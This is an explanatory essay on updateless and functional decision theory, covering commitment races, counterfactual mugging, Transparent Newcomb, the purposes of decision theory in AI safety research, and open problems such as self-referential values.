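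In the discussion below the post, a reader described a version of UDT that goes straight in Chicken only if it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Another asked how a human with far less computing power should play against it. The human should go straight, because the program will simulate her, find that she does not swerve, and swerve itself. The first reader suggested that the program could remove the incentive to become reckless by crashing into anyone who had done so to exploit it. To do this, the program must prove what its opponent will do without treating the opponent's action as fixed. No one had a general method for that, and the same problem is the obstacle in counterfactual mugging with a digit of pi.

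### What to let the choice depend on

Martín Soto, who had worked with Demski on updateless reasoning about logic, argued in 2024 that no decision theory is likely to escape this difficulty. An agent that acts on what it learns can respond well to its situation. But if others can foresee how it will respond, they can choose what it learns, or act on the expectation that it will adapt to them. An updateless agent avoids this problem by relying on its prior, but suffers if the prior is wrong. Many theories fall between these two extremes and update on only some information.

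The Chicken payoffs show how the balance depends on the prior. Suppose a driver can either commit to going straight or wait, see what the other driver does, and make the best reply. With probability e, he can foresee which she will choose and takes advantage of it, so he swerves if she commits and goes straight if she waits. Otherwise, he has already fixed his move without regard to hers, and she thinks there is a 90% chance that it is to swerve. Committing is then worth

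3.6(1 − e) + 4e,

and waiting is worth

3.7(1 − e) + e.

She should wait only if e is below about 3%. If her prior chance of his swerving were 60%, the figures 3.6 and 3.7 would become 2.4 and 2.8, and waiting would be better if e were below about 12%. So when e is 5%, two drivers who differ only in the prior chance they give to his swerving should make opposite choices.

Soto argues that an agent does not avoid the choice by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because the difficulty moves to the procedure that makes that decision. If the procedure depends on what the agent has learned, others can exploit that dependence, and if it doesn't, the agent has already chosen a policy from its prior. FDT does not remove the difficulty, because it also starts from beliefs about how the agent's output affects other people's calculations. When those beliefs favour committing without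 further thought, an agent who follows FDT can end up in the same crash.

Yudkowsky disagreed that an updateless agent has reason to avoid information. He argued that such an agent responds to what it learns as its earlier self would have wanted, so it "should never need to remain ignorant of anything". He allowed an exception for cases where someone punishes the agent merely for knowing something, even though the punisher also loses by it. In Slepnev's bargaining game, for example, an updateless agent could adopt the policy of writing 5 whatever the human writes. If it then learned that she was going to write 9, it would still write 5, and both would get nothing. A human who foresaw this would write 5, so the agent's ability to simulate her would not hurt it.

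Soto agreed that an updateless agent may learn whatever it likes, and admitted that his description of agents as "scared" of information had been a caricature. But he maintained that the agent must still use its prior to decide which of its actions should depend on what it learns. In the bargaining game, an agent that always writes 5 earns nothing from people who write 9 no matter what, so the value of this policy depends on how common the agent expects such people to be. Agents with different priors may adopt conflicting policies, and Soto had found no convincing argument that very intelligent agents would converge on compatible ones.

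Soto's reply to Yudkowsky seems right. Information need not harm an agent that already has a good policy, but that fact does not help an agent find one. Soto also questioned the assumption that more intelligent agents would find coordination easier. A stronger player of the board game Go finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat a copy of itself. Similarly, intelligence helps bargainers find agreements but also helps each find ways to take a larger share.

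A reader proposed that a driver whose opponent has committed to going straight should sometimes go straight too, often enough to make him regret the commitment. If she does so with probability p, he gets 4(1 − p) on average. When p is above 25%, this is less than the 3 he could have had by agreeing that both should swerve. Her own average falls from 1 to below 0.75, but the policy may discourage future opponents from making the same commitment. Soto replied that the other driver might have a different idea of fairness and a policy of punishing her for acting on hers. The success of resistance therefore again depends on what each driver expects of the other.

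Another reader suggested that an agent should update on the results of calculations but not on observations. Such an agent pays in counterfactual mugging when the predictor uses a coin, and it never has a reason to avoid thinking. Since agents can think as much as they like before they act, commitment races should end sensibly. The agent refuses to pay when the predictor uses a digit of pi that the agent has worked out, but the reader accepted that loss because he doubted such offers would be common.

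Soto had two objections. He doubted, following the philosopher W. V. Quine, that one can draw a sharp line between what is true by logic and what an agent learns about the world. Another contributor answered that unlimited computation would settle every logical fact but leave facts about the world open. His second objection is harder to answer. An agent under this rule treats the results of calculations as settled, including what it works out about a rival's program. If it works out that the rival will go straight, it swerves, so a rival who does not follow the rule can still gain by committing first. Demski had leaned towards the same division in 2019, although he was uneasy about treating coins and logic so differently.

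### Possibilities nobody had thought of

A prior can also leave out a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023) is about an agent that commits to a plan and then thinks of a possibility that would have changed its mind. A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with if it had thought of everything it can think of now, and follows the best policy under that prior.

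The difference matters in a version of Chicken. Alice drives against a predictor who moves first but foresees how she would reply. If her policy is to go straight whatever he does, he swerves and she gets a payoff of 4. If her policy is to swerve when he goes straight, he goes straight and she gets 1. So she commits to going straight, but he goes straight anyway. It occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and go straight whatever the other driver would do.

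Suppose Alice decides that she should have given a probability of c to meeting a crazy predictor. Always going straight would then have been worth 4(1 − c), and swerving when the predictor goes straight would have been worth 1, so she should swerve if c is above 75%. An agent who updated in the ordinary way would swerve at any value of c, because the predictor has already moved. The open-minded agent still chooses as it would have at the outset, but with the newly recognized possibility included.

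An ordinary predictor can exploit this. If he knows that seeing him go straight will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, he goes straight and leaves her with 1 instead of 4. She could prevent this by refusing any change of plan that would let someone exploit her. But if c is 80%, going straight is worth 0.8 on average and swerving is worth 1, so protecting herself from exploitation lowers her expected score. *Open-minded updatelessness* therefore recommends the policy that is best by the revised prior, even if others can sometimes exploit it.

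Demski has defended the open-minded approach, mainly because he thinks an updateless agent with a broad, fixed prior would probably never learn from experience. Such a prior gives some weight to very strange hypotheses. Suppose it includes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a world ruled by lizards, who will give the agent $1,000,000 if its policy in ordinary worlds is to refuse to pay in counterfactual muggings. The expected value of that reward is $1,000. An agent who updates can see that there are no lizards and ignores them, but an updateless agent keeps refusing offers worth several hundred dollars because refusing would earn the reward in a world it knows it is not in.

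One reader replied that ordinary Bayesians have similar trouble if they believe strongly enough in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. The reader thought a reasonable prior would solve both problems. Demski answered that an agent who updates has ways of dealing with strange hypotheses that do not help an updateless one. Another reader expected the strange hypotheses to cancel out, since for every world that rewards a policy there might be one that punishes it. Demski thought they were unlikely to cancel completely.

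He also considered an agent that is unsure what to value. It thinks there is a 50% chance that only puppies matter and a 50% chance that only rainbows do, and it will receive evidence about which is right. Filling the world with the right thing is worth 100 if that is rainbows and 90 if it is puppies, which are harder to make. Filling it with the wrong thing is worth nothing. Following the evidence has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 90 = 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows, so an updateless agent will learn from the evidence.

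The result changes if each hypothesis also values what happens in the world where the other is true. Always making rainbows then scores 200 points if rainbows matter, 100 for each world, and averages 100. Following the evidence still averages 95, because under either hypothesis it makes the right thing in only one of the two worlds. So the agent makes rainbows even after learning that only puppies matter. Demski concludes that an agent should be able to find out that its prior was wrong, even if it remains updateless about the outcome of a coin toss.

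The open-minded approach needs a way to decide which prior the agent should have had. Ordinary updating cannot provide one, because the agent gave the new possibility no probability to revise. *Open-minded updatelessness* does not settle on a method, and notes that simple proposals, such as giving all hypotheses equal weight or keeping the ratios between old ones, have known problems. Soto thought that the approach helps an agent find partial commitments that look good by its current prior, but does not remove the trade-off between learning and avoiding exploitation.

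### Making a crash less harmful

Agents might also try to limit the damage when their commitments clash. One proposal is to make commitments binding only after a compulsory delay, during which agents can see what the others have announced and then confirm or withdraw their own commitments. Two drivers who had both announced that they would go straight could then reconsider, although each would still prefer the other to withdraw.

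Soto mentions safe Pareto improvements as another partial remedy. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe, in Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer's sense, if this is guaranteed without anyone having to predict how the parties will play. Suppose the two drivers send representatives in their place and agree to install brakes that stop both cars just before a crash. The representatives still lose time and dent their bumpers, so this outcome is worth 0.5 to each side instead of 0, while the other three outcomes stay the same. However likely a crash was before, neither driver is now worse off, and they do not have to agree on who should swerve.

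This works only if the representatives drive as they would have without the brakes. If they take the softer crash into account, going straight becomes more attractive. Without brakes, a representative goes straight if she thinks the chance that the other will swerve is above 50%. With a crash worth 0.5, she goes straight if she thinks that chance is above a third. Two representatives who each put it at 40% would have swerved and scored 3 each, but now they go straight and score 0.5 each. The owners therefore have to instruct their representatives to treat the softer crash as if it were a crash without brakes, and each owner must be able to check that the other has done so. The parties also need some contact before they commit, which agents in a commitment race may try to avoid.

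Neither the remedies nor the theories themselves require the agents to care about each other. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Benja Fallenstein stress that a UDT agent cooperates with its copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma because this gets it 2 points instead of 1, and that it gives no weight to the copy's payoff. In their version, a lone defector gets 3 points and the other player 0, so the agent would defect against a partner with less than a 75% chance of matching its choice. An agent that valued its partner's points as much as its own would cooperate whatever that chance was, because each act of cooperation adds a point to their joint score.

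The same self-interest makes a UDT agent refuse blackmail, and can make it bully the other driver in Chicken if it expects them to swerve. The agent has no self-interested reason to cooperate with a partner whose choices do not depend on what the agent does and who has nothing to offer or withhold. If it treats such a partner well, that must be because of its values.

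## 2015 to 2026: what researchers say decision theory is for

Some recommendations from the earlier debates look reasonable to someone designing a machine but absurd to someone advising a friend, so whether they count against a theory depends partly on what the theory is for. Few researchers say outright whether they think decision theory is mainly about cooperation or about limited cognition, so readers usually have to infer their position from their stated aims.

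*Decision Theory and Rationality* (Buchak 2009), a review of a book by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, lists three aims of decision theory. Decision-makers use it to guide their own actions, and theorists use it to assess decision-makers and to predict and explain what they do. Bermúdez asked whether one theory could serve all three aims. He thought any version had to specify what utility and preference are, how finely to distinguish outcomes, and how to constrain choice over time. None of these questions is about other agents or the difficulty of calculation.

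Economists have had similar doubts about their aims. In *Questions in Decision Theory*, Gilboa described a field "at a crossroad", where researchers were again asking about its purpose more than half a century after its founding works. He attributed this partly to experiments that went against the classical theory and partly to the field's success, since researchers trying to refine their answers may find that they have to define their questions better. Gilboa, Rouziou and Sibony (2018) recall that the theory had once seemed both to describe how people decide and to recommend how they should. In *How (not) to do decision theory*, Dekel and Lipman (2010) discuss its "positive" use, which is to describe and explain, as part of economics. Their general aim suggests that they would judge a model of limited cognition by whether it helps to explain economic behaviour.

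### Describing choosers and advising them

The purpose of decision theory also affects what its terms mean. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts two readings of utilities and probabilities. Philosophers usually adopt the mentalistic reading, on which they are real features of a person's psychology, while economists usually adopt the behaviouristic reading, on which they only represent her preferences. Okasha argues that the mentalistic reading is better for describing people, but that a theory of how they should choose needs the behaviouristic one.

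Suppose a woman's preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and she is indifferent between a week in Rome and a gamble with a 70% chance of her best outcome and a 30% chance of her worst. If the best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst 0, Rome has a utility of 0.7. On the behaviouristic reading, this number only represents her indifference. Advice to maximise expected utility is then advice to keep her preferences in line with the axioms, and anyone who finds the axioms convincing has a reason to follow it. On the mentalistic reading, 0.7 measures how much she wants to go to Rome, which could help to explain what she does. But she might ask why she should choose by the average strength of her desires if she would rather play safe.

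The behaviouristic reading leaves little room for limited cognition, because two people with the same preferences count as the same kind of chooser even if one works out what she prefers in a second and the other needs a week. Someone who thinks the hard problems lie in how people work out their preferences needs a theory that also describes that process.

Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, argues that the theory describes how a certain kind of idealised decider decides, and he rejects the idea that it should advise anyone. He thinks the idealisation is useful because it helps explain what happens in the real world. For example, supermarket queues tend to be about equally long. A model in which shoppers know the length of every queue and join the shortest explains this fairly well, although real shoppers only glance around.

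According to Weatherson, people should not imitate these ideal deciders or try to become more like them, because much of what the deciders do makes sense only because they differ from us. An ideal buyer of the pi ticket knows the digit and would stake everything on it, but a person who copied that confidence without the knowledge would probably be ruined. If Weatherson is right, the ticket does not refute expected utility theory, because the difference between people and the ideal is too large to ignore in this case. His view therefore seems to free decision theory from having to solve the problem of limited cognition, but it also gives up on advising people who have only ten seconds to decide.

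### Becoming less confused about reasoning

AI safety researchers have given other reasons for studying decision theory. In *Comment on decision theory*, Bensinger wrote that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute studied it because its researchers had found a cluster of confusing issues, such as counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination. They took these as evidence of "holes or anomalies" in the current understanding of what good reasoning is and how it works. He said the institute was not trying to ensure that AI systems would be "decision-theoretic".

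Bensinger's list leaves both answers open. The five-and-ten problem shows that counterfactuals can confuse a single agent, whereas coordination needs at least two. In 2021 he described the common theme of the institute's wider research as trying to drop assumptions that fail when an agent is part of its environment. One is that the agent knows everything that follows from its beliefs, and dropping it brings in limited cognition. Another is that the agent and the environment affect each other only through simple, known channels. Dropping that one allows for predictors and copies, but also for an agent that damages its own hardware. This suggests that Bensinger traces both kinds of difficulty to the same cause, namely that the agent is part of the world it reasons about.

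Dai, who proposed UDT, published his own list of purposes in 2019. He thought research on decision theory could

1. provide information about the nature of rationality and of philosophy itself, including whether philosophers can make real progress on such questions,
2. improve understanding of how AI systems might fail because of flawed decision procedures,
3. make progress on related puzzles, among them free will, logical uncertainty, counterfactuals, updatelessness and coordination, and
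4. put human rationality on firmer foundations.

Logical uncertainty and coordination appear side by side under the third purpose, and Dai ranked neither above the other.

A reader objected that the first, third and fourth purposes could justify many kinds of research. For example, he found much of the discussion of the replication crisis in science philosophically unsatisfying, and asked whether writing up his thoughts on it would count as AI safety work. He also asked whether Dai had considered other ways to serve these purposes before choosing decision theory. Dai said he had not, though he had since added some to his interests. He explained that he had meant to say why decision theory still interested him even though he doubted anyone would solve it definitively, not to claim that it deserved more effort than other fields.

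Dai did compare decision theory with one other problem, how to tell whether a physical system is having a good or a bad experience, and found decision theory more tractable. A decision theory has to handle many problems at once, so it is easier to notice when a proposal is a real improvement. He conceded that the lack of clear progress in recent years could be an argument against this. The reader's objection therefore seems to stand for three of the four purposes, and the case for decision theory in particular depends on a judgement about tractability that Dai held tentatively.

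Dai also did not expect the research to show that an AI system's decision-making was free of flaws. When another reader asked how anyone could trust a system to correct flaws that nobody could check for, Dai replied that no formal definition of such a flaw exists, and that a definition could be flawed too. He compared the situation to factoring a large number, where looking for a good algorithm is much easier than looking for the factors directly. Similarly, he thought it more promising to understand how people do philosophy well, so that a machine could do it and find its own mistakes.

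### Preventing conflict between powerful systems

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that grew out of the Effective Altruism Foundation, comes closest to directly stating the choice between cooperation and limited cognition. Its agenda is about how to avoid conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. The Effective Altruism Foundation's *Foundations of rational agency*, the part of the agenda on decision theory, covers two questions. The first is what limits on computation imply for how agents should choose, especially when such AI systems interact. The second is how agents should handle non-causal links between their decisions and those of other agents.

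So the agenda includes both subjects, but it values the study of limited cognition largely for what it could contribute to cooperation. In one of its two examples, programs that read each other's code have to act on what the other program will output, a logical fact they may not have time to work out. In the other, an agent that suspects its model of the world leaves something out has a reason not to bind itself, even when a commitment would protect it from exploitation. The Effective Altruism Foundation knew of no decision theory for agents who expect to add new hypotheses to their model later. Cooperation could be the main reason to study decision theory even if limited cognition were the main reason it is hard.

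On the second question, the agenda adapts Hofstadter's experiment. Twenty people each send in C or D. Sending C gives everyone else $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Suppose a participant thinks the probability that each of the other 19 sends C is higher by d if she sends C than if she sends D. An EDT agent then expects 19 × $2 × d = $38d more from the others if she sends C, so she sends C if this exceeds the $5 from sending D, which requires d to be above about 13%. With a million other participants, d would only need to be above 0.00025%.

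The size of the universe matters in this arithmetic because an infinite universe may contain infinitely many agents who reason somewhat like us, and even a faint correlation with each of them could outweigh everything we cause nearby. The agenda also cites an argument that someone unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT should lean towards theories that count such correlations, because far more is at stake if those theories are right. The agenda suggests that handling such problems correctly may matter more than giving AI systems the right goals.

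That conclusion depends on d not shrinking as the number of agents grows, and according to the agenda, nobody has a precise account of what d measures. Two agents might be correlated because they tend to make the same choices in some range of problems, or because they have similar source code. An agent's act might also be evidence about how many agents like it exist. The agenda also says that its formal tools may be of little use for the AI systems people actually build.

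Better decision theory might also fail to prevent conflict. Soto doubted that very intelligent agents would converge on compatible policies. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* makes the same point about advanced AI systems that bargain. It adds that systems that can read each other's code could cooperate for ordinary causal reasons, without any new decision theory.

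Researchers also disagree about whether cooperation belongs in the definition of a good decision-maker. In the discussion below Finnveden's post, Demski thought it reasonable to require that agents who use the same algorithm reach a Pareto-optimal outcome. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails this test because both agents would do better if they both cooperated. Kosoy expected good agents in general to reach only a Nash equilibrium, which allows mutual defection. She agreed that the stronger requirement was worth studying, but asked how similar two algorithms would have to be, how much worse the requirement would make agents do in other situations, and whether it was essential to rationality.

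### Acts, policies and agents

Wyeth has argued that much of the disagreement arises because people use "decision theory" as the name for three subjects. An action theory is about which act is best. It ignores how the decision-maker works and treats the decision-maker as separate from the rest of the universe, as CDT roughly does. A policy theory is about which policy is best when the environment may have information about the policy and respond to it directly. Wyeth puts FDT and some versions of EDT here. An agent theory is about which agent it would be best to build, given that the agent is a physical thing with limited computing power. Embedded agency and bounded optimality belong here.

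Each of these theories makes fewer simplifying assumptions than the one before. Wyeth therefore thinks that whether CDT or EDT is better depends on which simplifications suit the purpose, just as it does when comparing EDT with embedded agency. If the world were full of predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem, he would design an agent to take one box. When choosing for himself, he would take one box only because he thinks there is about a 50% chance that he is the predictor's simulation. If he knew he wasn't, he would take both.

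Wyeth also compares the theories by their practical results. Action theory underlies most game-playing programs and much of robotics. He knows of no useful application of policy theory, although people can sometimes read each other's policies, as when a wife can tell her husband is dishonest. Agent theory has no general solution, and its question may be too broad to have one, since the best thing to build if a flood is coming, for example, might be a boat.

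Wyeth's division fits the two answers fairly closely, although he does not say so. Most of the cases that separate policy theory from action theory involve someone who reads or predicts the agent, and agent theory brings in computing limits. He also says that agent theory should ultimately decide between CDT and EDT because it is more fundamental. If so, limited cognition is the deeper subject, and cooperation is part of what a complete account of it would cover. His practical comparison is weaker evidence, because a simpler theory would probably find applications sooner, however valuable the others turn out to be.

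Others have drawn a similar line between judging acts and designing agents. The philosopher Hilary Greaves said in an interview that she could not tell whether FDT and its relatives were genuine competitors to the established theories, because nobody had written them up with comparable rigour. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who attributes much of the academic lack of interest to a disagreement over "what is the project of decision theory?" In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant sympathetic to CDT said that neither he nor the other CDT supporters he knew would build an AI system that always followed it. They use CDT to judge which acts are rational, and building a machine that sometimes violates CDT can be a rational act.

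An opponent replied that the two questions cannot be separated. If someone learned to copy human minds into computers tomorrow, a supporter of CDT could face a Prisoner's Dilemma with his own copy. He would have to decide whether to defect, and knowing what kind of agent he would have built would not help him.

### Three standpoints

In *coherent care*, which is partly a reply to Wyeth, Demski also distinguishes three approaches, but he regards them as standpoints within one field. From the advice standpoint, decision theory is the study of good advice about decisions on any subject. From the design standpoint, it is about building decision procedures that choose well. From the naturalist standpoint, it is a theory of agents as things we observe in the world, and it should help us understand how they make decisions.

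Each standpoint comes with its own idea of what a decision problem is. An adviser starts with a person who has certain beliefs and desires and several available acts. Demski calls this a decision-point. A decision procedure is a function that takes a decision-point and returns an act. For a designer, he defines a decision problem as a function that takes a whole procedure and returns a world, possibly with some element of chance. In symbols,

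procedure: decision-point → act

problem: procedure → world.

The outcome of the problem can depend on what the procedure chooses at several decision points, including ones that only a predictor imagines, but not on the procedure's source code. A decision theory does well if its procedure leads to good worlds across a wide range of problems.

The definition lets a designer check whether an agent that uses a given decision procedure could be in the situation a problem describes. A CDT agent could not be in the smoking lesion problem, for example, because in a population of CDT agents everyone would smoke and only 50% of smokers would get cancer, not the 80% the agent is told. Demski thinks it is unfair to give an agent a false description of a problem and then blame the agent for a wrong answer. He wants problems to be calibrated, meaning that the probabilities given to the agent match what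 happens when that agent faces the problem.

Lewis had argued against such a requirement because he wanted a theory that could also guide people who do not know themselves well. Demski sees that aim as natural for an adviser, whose clients may have all sorts of flaws, but a designer has no reason to build in flaws on purpose. Demski admits that real agents are often badly wrong about their circumstances, and he treats calibration as a stand-in for a proper account of how agents learn.

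### Transparent Newcomb

Demski tests his definition on a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor always fills the small box. It fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the large box full, would leave the small one behind. The agent sees that both boxes are full, and she may take both or only the large one.

If the boxes hold $1,000 and $1,000,000 when full, the four possible policies earn the following on average:

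| Policy | Predictor always right | Predictor right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| **Leave the small box only if the large one is full** | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| **Always leave the small box** | $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| **Always take the small box** | $1,000 | $11,000 |
| **Take the small box only if the large one is full** | $0 | $10,010 |

UDT recommends the first policy. (Demski mistakenly describes the large box as empty and recommends leaving the small box even then. As a reader pointed out, an agent who sees an empty large box should take the small one.) CDT and EDT both recommend the third. EDT recommends taking one box in the original problem because doing so is evidence that the million is there. Here the agent can already see the million, so her choice gives her no further evidence about it, and taking the small box adds $1,000.

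Neither side disputes these figures. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says that taking both boxes is rational even though almost everyone who takes only one ends up with a million. Few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class that Schwarz taught were reasoning as EDT does. Many were thinking about the value of committing oneself to take one box, and after some discussion they agreed that their reasons applied to transparent boxes too.

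MacAskill's critique of FDT argued that both sides are right, because UDT evaluates policies and the other theories evaluate acts. Wyeth's view is similar. Demski thinks this is a mistake. On his definition, every theory supplies a procedure, so the procedures can be tested on the same problem and their results compared. Anyone who judges procedures by their average results has to conclude that UDT does better in Transparent Newcomb and in counterfactual mugging.

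The argument depends on that condition, because Schwarz can accept the definition and the table and still deny that a procedure's average result determines which of its acts are rational. The definition shows that the theories are rivals as designs, but not that they are rivals as advice to someone who can already see the million. Some readers also disagree with Demski about which problems are well defined. One found the smoking lesion acceptable because the link between smoking and cancer is loose enough to leave the agent some freedom. He found Transparent Newcomb incoherent because someone who sees a full box filled by a perfect predictor cannot then take both boxes.

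The result also depends on what calibration means. Demski prefers a definition under which the agent's beliefs have to be accurate only for things she really observes, so the predictor can imagine an agent who is certain she sees a full box, even though no such box exists. Under a stricter definition, the predictor isn't allowed to fool even the imagined agent, so she knows only that she seems to see a full box and that she may be imaginary.

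This changes CDT's advice. Let h be the probability that she is in the predictor's imagination, and suppose she cares about how much money the real agent gets. If she is imaginary, taking the small box causes the predictor to leave the large one empty, so the real agent gets $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. If she is real, taking it adds $1,000. She should leave it if

$999,000h > $1,000(1 − h),

which is true when h is above 0.1%. A CDT agent who thinks she is as likely to be imaginary as real therefore leaves the small box, and the theories no longer disagree.

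Demski prefers the looser definition because it seems to cover more problems, though he could imagine deciding that the two are equally general. The stricter one also requires a value for h, and the absent-minded driver problem shows how hard it is to agree on such probabilities. If the predictor imagined the agent a few more times without using the results, h would rise and the problem would change. The stricter definition is still reasonable, and it suggests that part of the conflict between the theories comes from allowing predictors to imagine agents who are wrong about where they are.

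Demski makes a different argument, from the naturalist standpoint, against the idea that both sides are right. The things we recognise as agents have many parts that serve common purposes. A shark's skin, for example, helps it glide through water. Good advice to such a system should not set its parts against each other. But if both sides are right, an agent should become someone who leaves the small box, and should also take the small box when she sees the million. Her earlier and later selves then have reason to work against each other. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly describes an updateless choice as cooperation with one's past self, which would make cooperation central even to a theory of one agent.

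Conflict is harder to define. Demski suggests that a procedure might have to be Pareto-optimal for all the decision-points that the problem depends on. In Transparent Newcomb, however, an agent who sees a full box is sure that it is full and that leaving the small box would make her $1,000 worse off, so taking both passes this test. It fails only if we judge her by what she believed before she looked, and the two sides disagree about whether to do that.

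Demski does not rely on this version of the principle and is also exploring another, in which an agent's decision-points share an uncertainty about what she values. For example, she might care only about money in the real world but not know which world is real until the coin lands. She could then refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging without being in conflict with herself. An agent without this uncertainty should be fully updateless. Demski says he has not fully worked this version out. If it succeeds, it would permit some of the behaviour that the rest of his essay argues against.

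### A prior that the problem does not supply

Demski acknowledges that UDT has a drawback that CDT and EDT do not. CDT and EDT require only the decision-point, meaning the agent's present beliefs and desires and the acts available to her (CDT also requires information about what causes what). UDT requires the prior as well, which is not part of the problem as Demski defines it.

Take two versions of counterfactual mugging. In the first, the chance of heads was 50%, so a policy of paying $100 on tails for the sake of $10,000 on heads gains $4,950 on average. In the second, the chance of heads was only 0.5%, and the same policy loses

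0.995 × $100 − 0.005 × $10,000 = $49.50.

Suppose the agent's present beliefs don't record these odds. In both versions she is certain of tails and has $100 to lose, so the procedure receives the same decision-point and must return the same act. It does badly in the second version if it pays and in the first if it refuses. UDT identifies the best procedure for each problem once someone supplies the prior, but no single procedure is best for both.

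The drawback is small for Bayesian agents such as AIXI, which have a prior built in. It is larger for an agent whose concepts change, because her original prior may not cover the concepts she now uses. One remedy is to include the prior in the decision-point alongside her present beliefs, which leads to a form of open-minded updatelessness. The designer must still decide what the prior should contain. Which mathematical truths it should include from the start is, according to Demski, one of the main philosophical problems for supporters of UDT.

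## 2023 to 2026: the unsolved problems and what each depends on

The choice of a prior is not the only difficulty that supporters of UDT have found in it. In 2023 Dai wrote, in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, that he was not sure whether the theory he had proposed fourteen years earlier was even on the right track. At first it had seemed to solve several problems together, among them Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and cooperation with a copy. Further work turned up new problems, and Dai listed seven:

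1. An agent whose values refer to itself ("my pleasure, not my copy's") has a reason to change those values.
2. Commitment races can turn on who has done which calculations, and nobody knows how to make an agent updateless about logic.
3. UDT treats rival views of anthropic reasoning, the drawing of conclusions from one's own existence, as differences in preference.
4. A few CDT agents in a population of mostly UDT-like agents do better than the rest.
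5. Game theory is more confusing for UDT agents than for CDT agents.
6. UDT agents work out correlations from source code, which people do not have.
7. Nobody has a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals.

By then Dai had mostly stopped working on decision theory. As far as he knew, nobody had a definitive solution to any of the seven, and he considered most of them wide open.

### Two cooperators and a defector

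The smallest version of the population problem has three agents, two who follow UDT or something close to it and one who follows CDT. A lottery picks two of them to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and neither knows which theory the other follows. With the usual payoffs, each gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A UDT agent is equally likely to meet the other UDT agent, whose choice will match hers, or the CDT agent, who will defect. Her expected payoff is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2 if she cooperates and 1 if she defects, so she cooperates. The CDT agent always meets a cooperator, so he gets 5. If he converted to UDT, all three would cooperate and he would get 4.

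This matters because one of the main arguments for UDT is that agents who follow other theories would want to become more like UDT agents. A CDT agent who expects to face Newcomb's predictor has a reason to do so, but the CDT agent in this game would lose a point by converting.

One reader thought that nothing here was special to decision theory. On this view, a person always gains when others wrongly believe their choices are correlated with his and he knows they are not, just as he gains when he can cheat unnoticed. Another reader said the advantage came from tricking others about one's code. Dai answered that nobody is tricked. Everyone knows that the group contains a CDT agent, and the UDT agents can assign the correct probability to meeting it, but they still cooperate because a payoff of 2 is better than a payoff of 1.

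A third reader attributed the result to the sizes of the groups. Suppose two groups play a large tournament, and each picks the strategy with the highest average score for its own members. The smaller group makes up a fifth of the players, and the larger group cooperates. Members of the smaller group average 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1 = 4.2 by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so they defect. The larger group then averages 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, which is better than the 1 point everyone would get if both groups defected. On this account, the UDT agents score less because they act for a larger group. With these payoffs, the smaller group loses its advantage once it exceeds a quarter of the players, because its members then meet each other so often that they do better by cooperating.

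Dai replied that being in the minority does not help a UDT agent. If one UDT agent joins two CDT agents, all three defect and each gets a payoff of 1. The reader said this was because CDT agents cannot act as a group. Dai also objected that UDT agents do not care about each other, since one would take over another if it could do so without bad consequences for itself.

The reader then suggested a way for concern about others to follow from the theory. An agent wakes up with its goals in a sealed envelope. Before opening the envelope, it can commit to cooperating with every agent that wakes in the same position. It would later refuse to kill a sleeping agent for five dollars, because the victim would lose more than the killer gained. However, this works only for an agent that can set its goals aside at the start. An agent that already knows its goals may see no reason to make the commitment.

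UDT agents might instead defect to deter others from following CDT. This could influence an engineer deciding what kind of agent to build. But if the CDT agent arose from a random mutation, defecting deters no one, and the UDT agents get 1 instead of 2.

The game shows that the best theory for an agent to follow can depend on which theories the others follow. Dai's point is therefore a valid objection to the claim that every agent would gain by adopting UDT. The game does not show that CDT is the better theory, because three UDT agents would get 4 each, while three CDT agents would get 1 each.

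Games with more players add to the confusion. *Decision Theory Paradox* considers populations that play three-way Prisoner's Dilemmas. The populations contain agents that follow timeless decision theory (a forerunner of FDT), agents that always defect, and CliqueBots, which cooperate only if both of the other players are CliqueBots. CliqueBots take over nearly the whole population, whatever the initial proportions. This is probably because two timeless agents gain by cooperating even when the third player exploits them and gains more than they do, while CliqueBots never help an outsider in this way.

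### Values that refer to oneself

Most people value their own pleasure above a stranger's, and such values become unstable when people can be copied. Suppose a machine will duplicate a woman tonight and number the two resulting people 1 and 2. Tomorrow, number 1 can press a button that gives her $10 and takes $100 from number 2. Tonight the woman has no reason to favour either of them. If she thinks she is equally likely to wake up as 1 or 2, the button is worth

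0.5 × $10 − 0.5 × $100 = −$45

to her, so she wants number 1 to leave it alone. But number 1 cares about her own money and will gain $10 by pressing it. The woman therefore has a reason tonight to replace her concern for "me" with an equal concern for both.

The case has the same structure as counterfactual mugging, with the number in place of the coin. UDT avoids the conflict because it assigns utilities to whole worlds. A world contains both women, and nothing in it marks one of them as "me". Dai thinks this only assumes the problem away, because people seem to have values that depend on which person is "me".

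Kosoy compared the two women to the successive selves of someone who always wants her pleasure now. Kosoy thinks it is always sensible to commit to caring about one's copies, and that rational agents should settle such disagreements by negotiating with themselves. That is good advice for the woman tonight, but it is less persuasive for number 1, who has nothing to gain from negotiating once she knows her number.

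A reader suggested that an agent who might be a copy should serve the original's interests. A simulated agent would then pay in counterfactual mugging for the sake of the real one, while staying selfish in the ordinary sense. Another reader objected that there is not always a clear original, for instance if the machine destroys the first body and builds two new ones. The first reader replied that the agent could then follow whatever the original would have said about who counts as her successor. This again leaves the decision to the earlier self, and number 1 may still ask why she should accept it.

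### Conclusions from one's own existence

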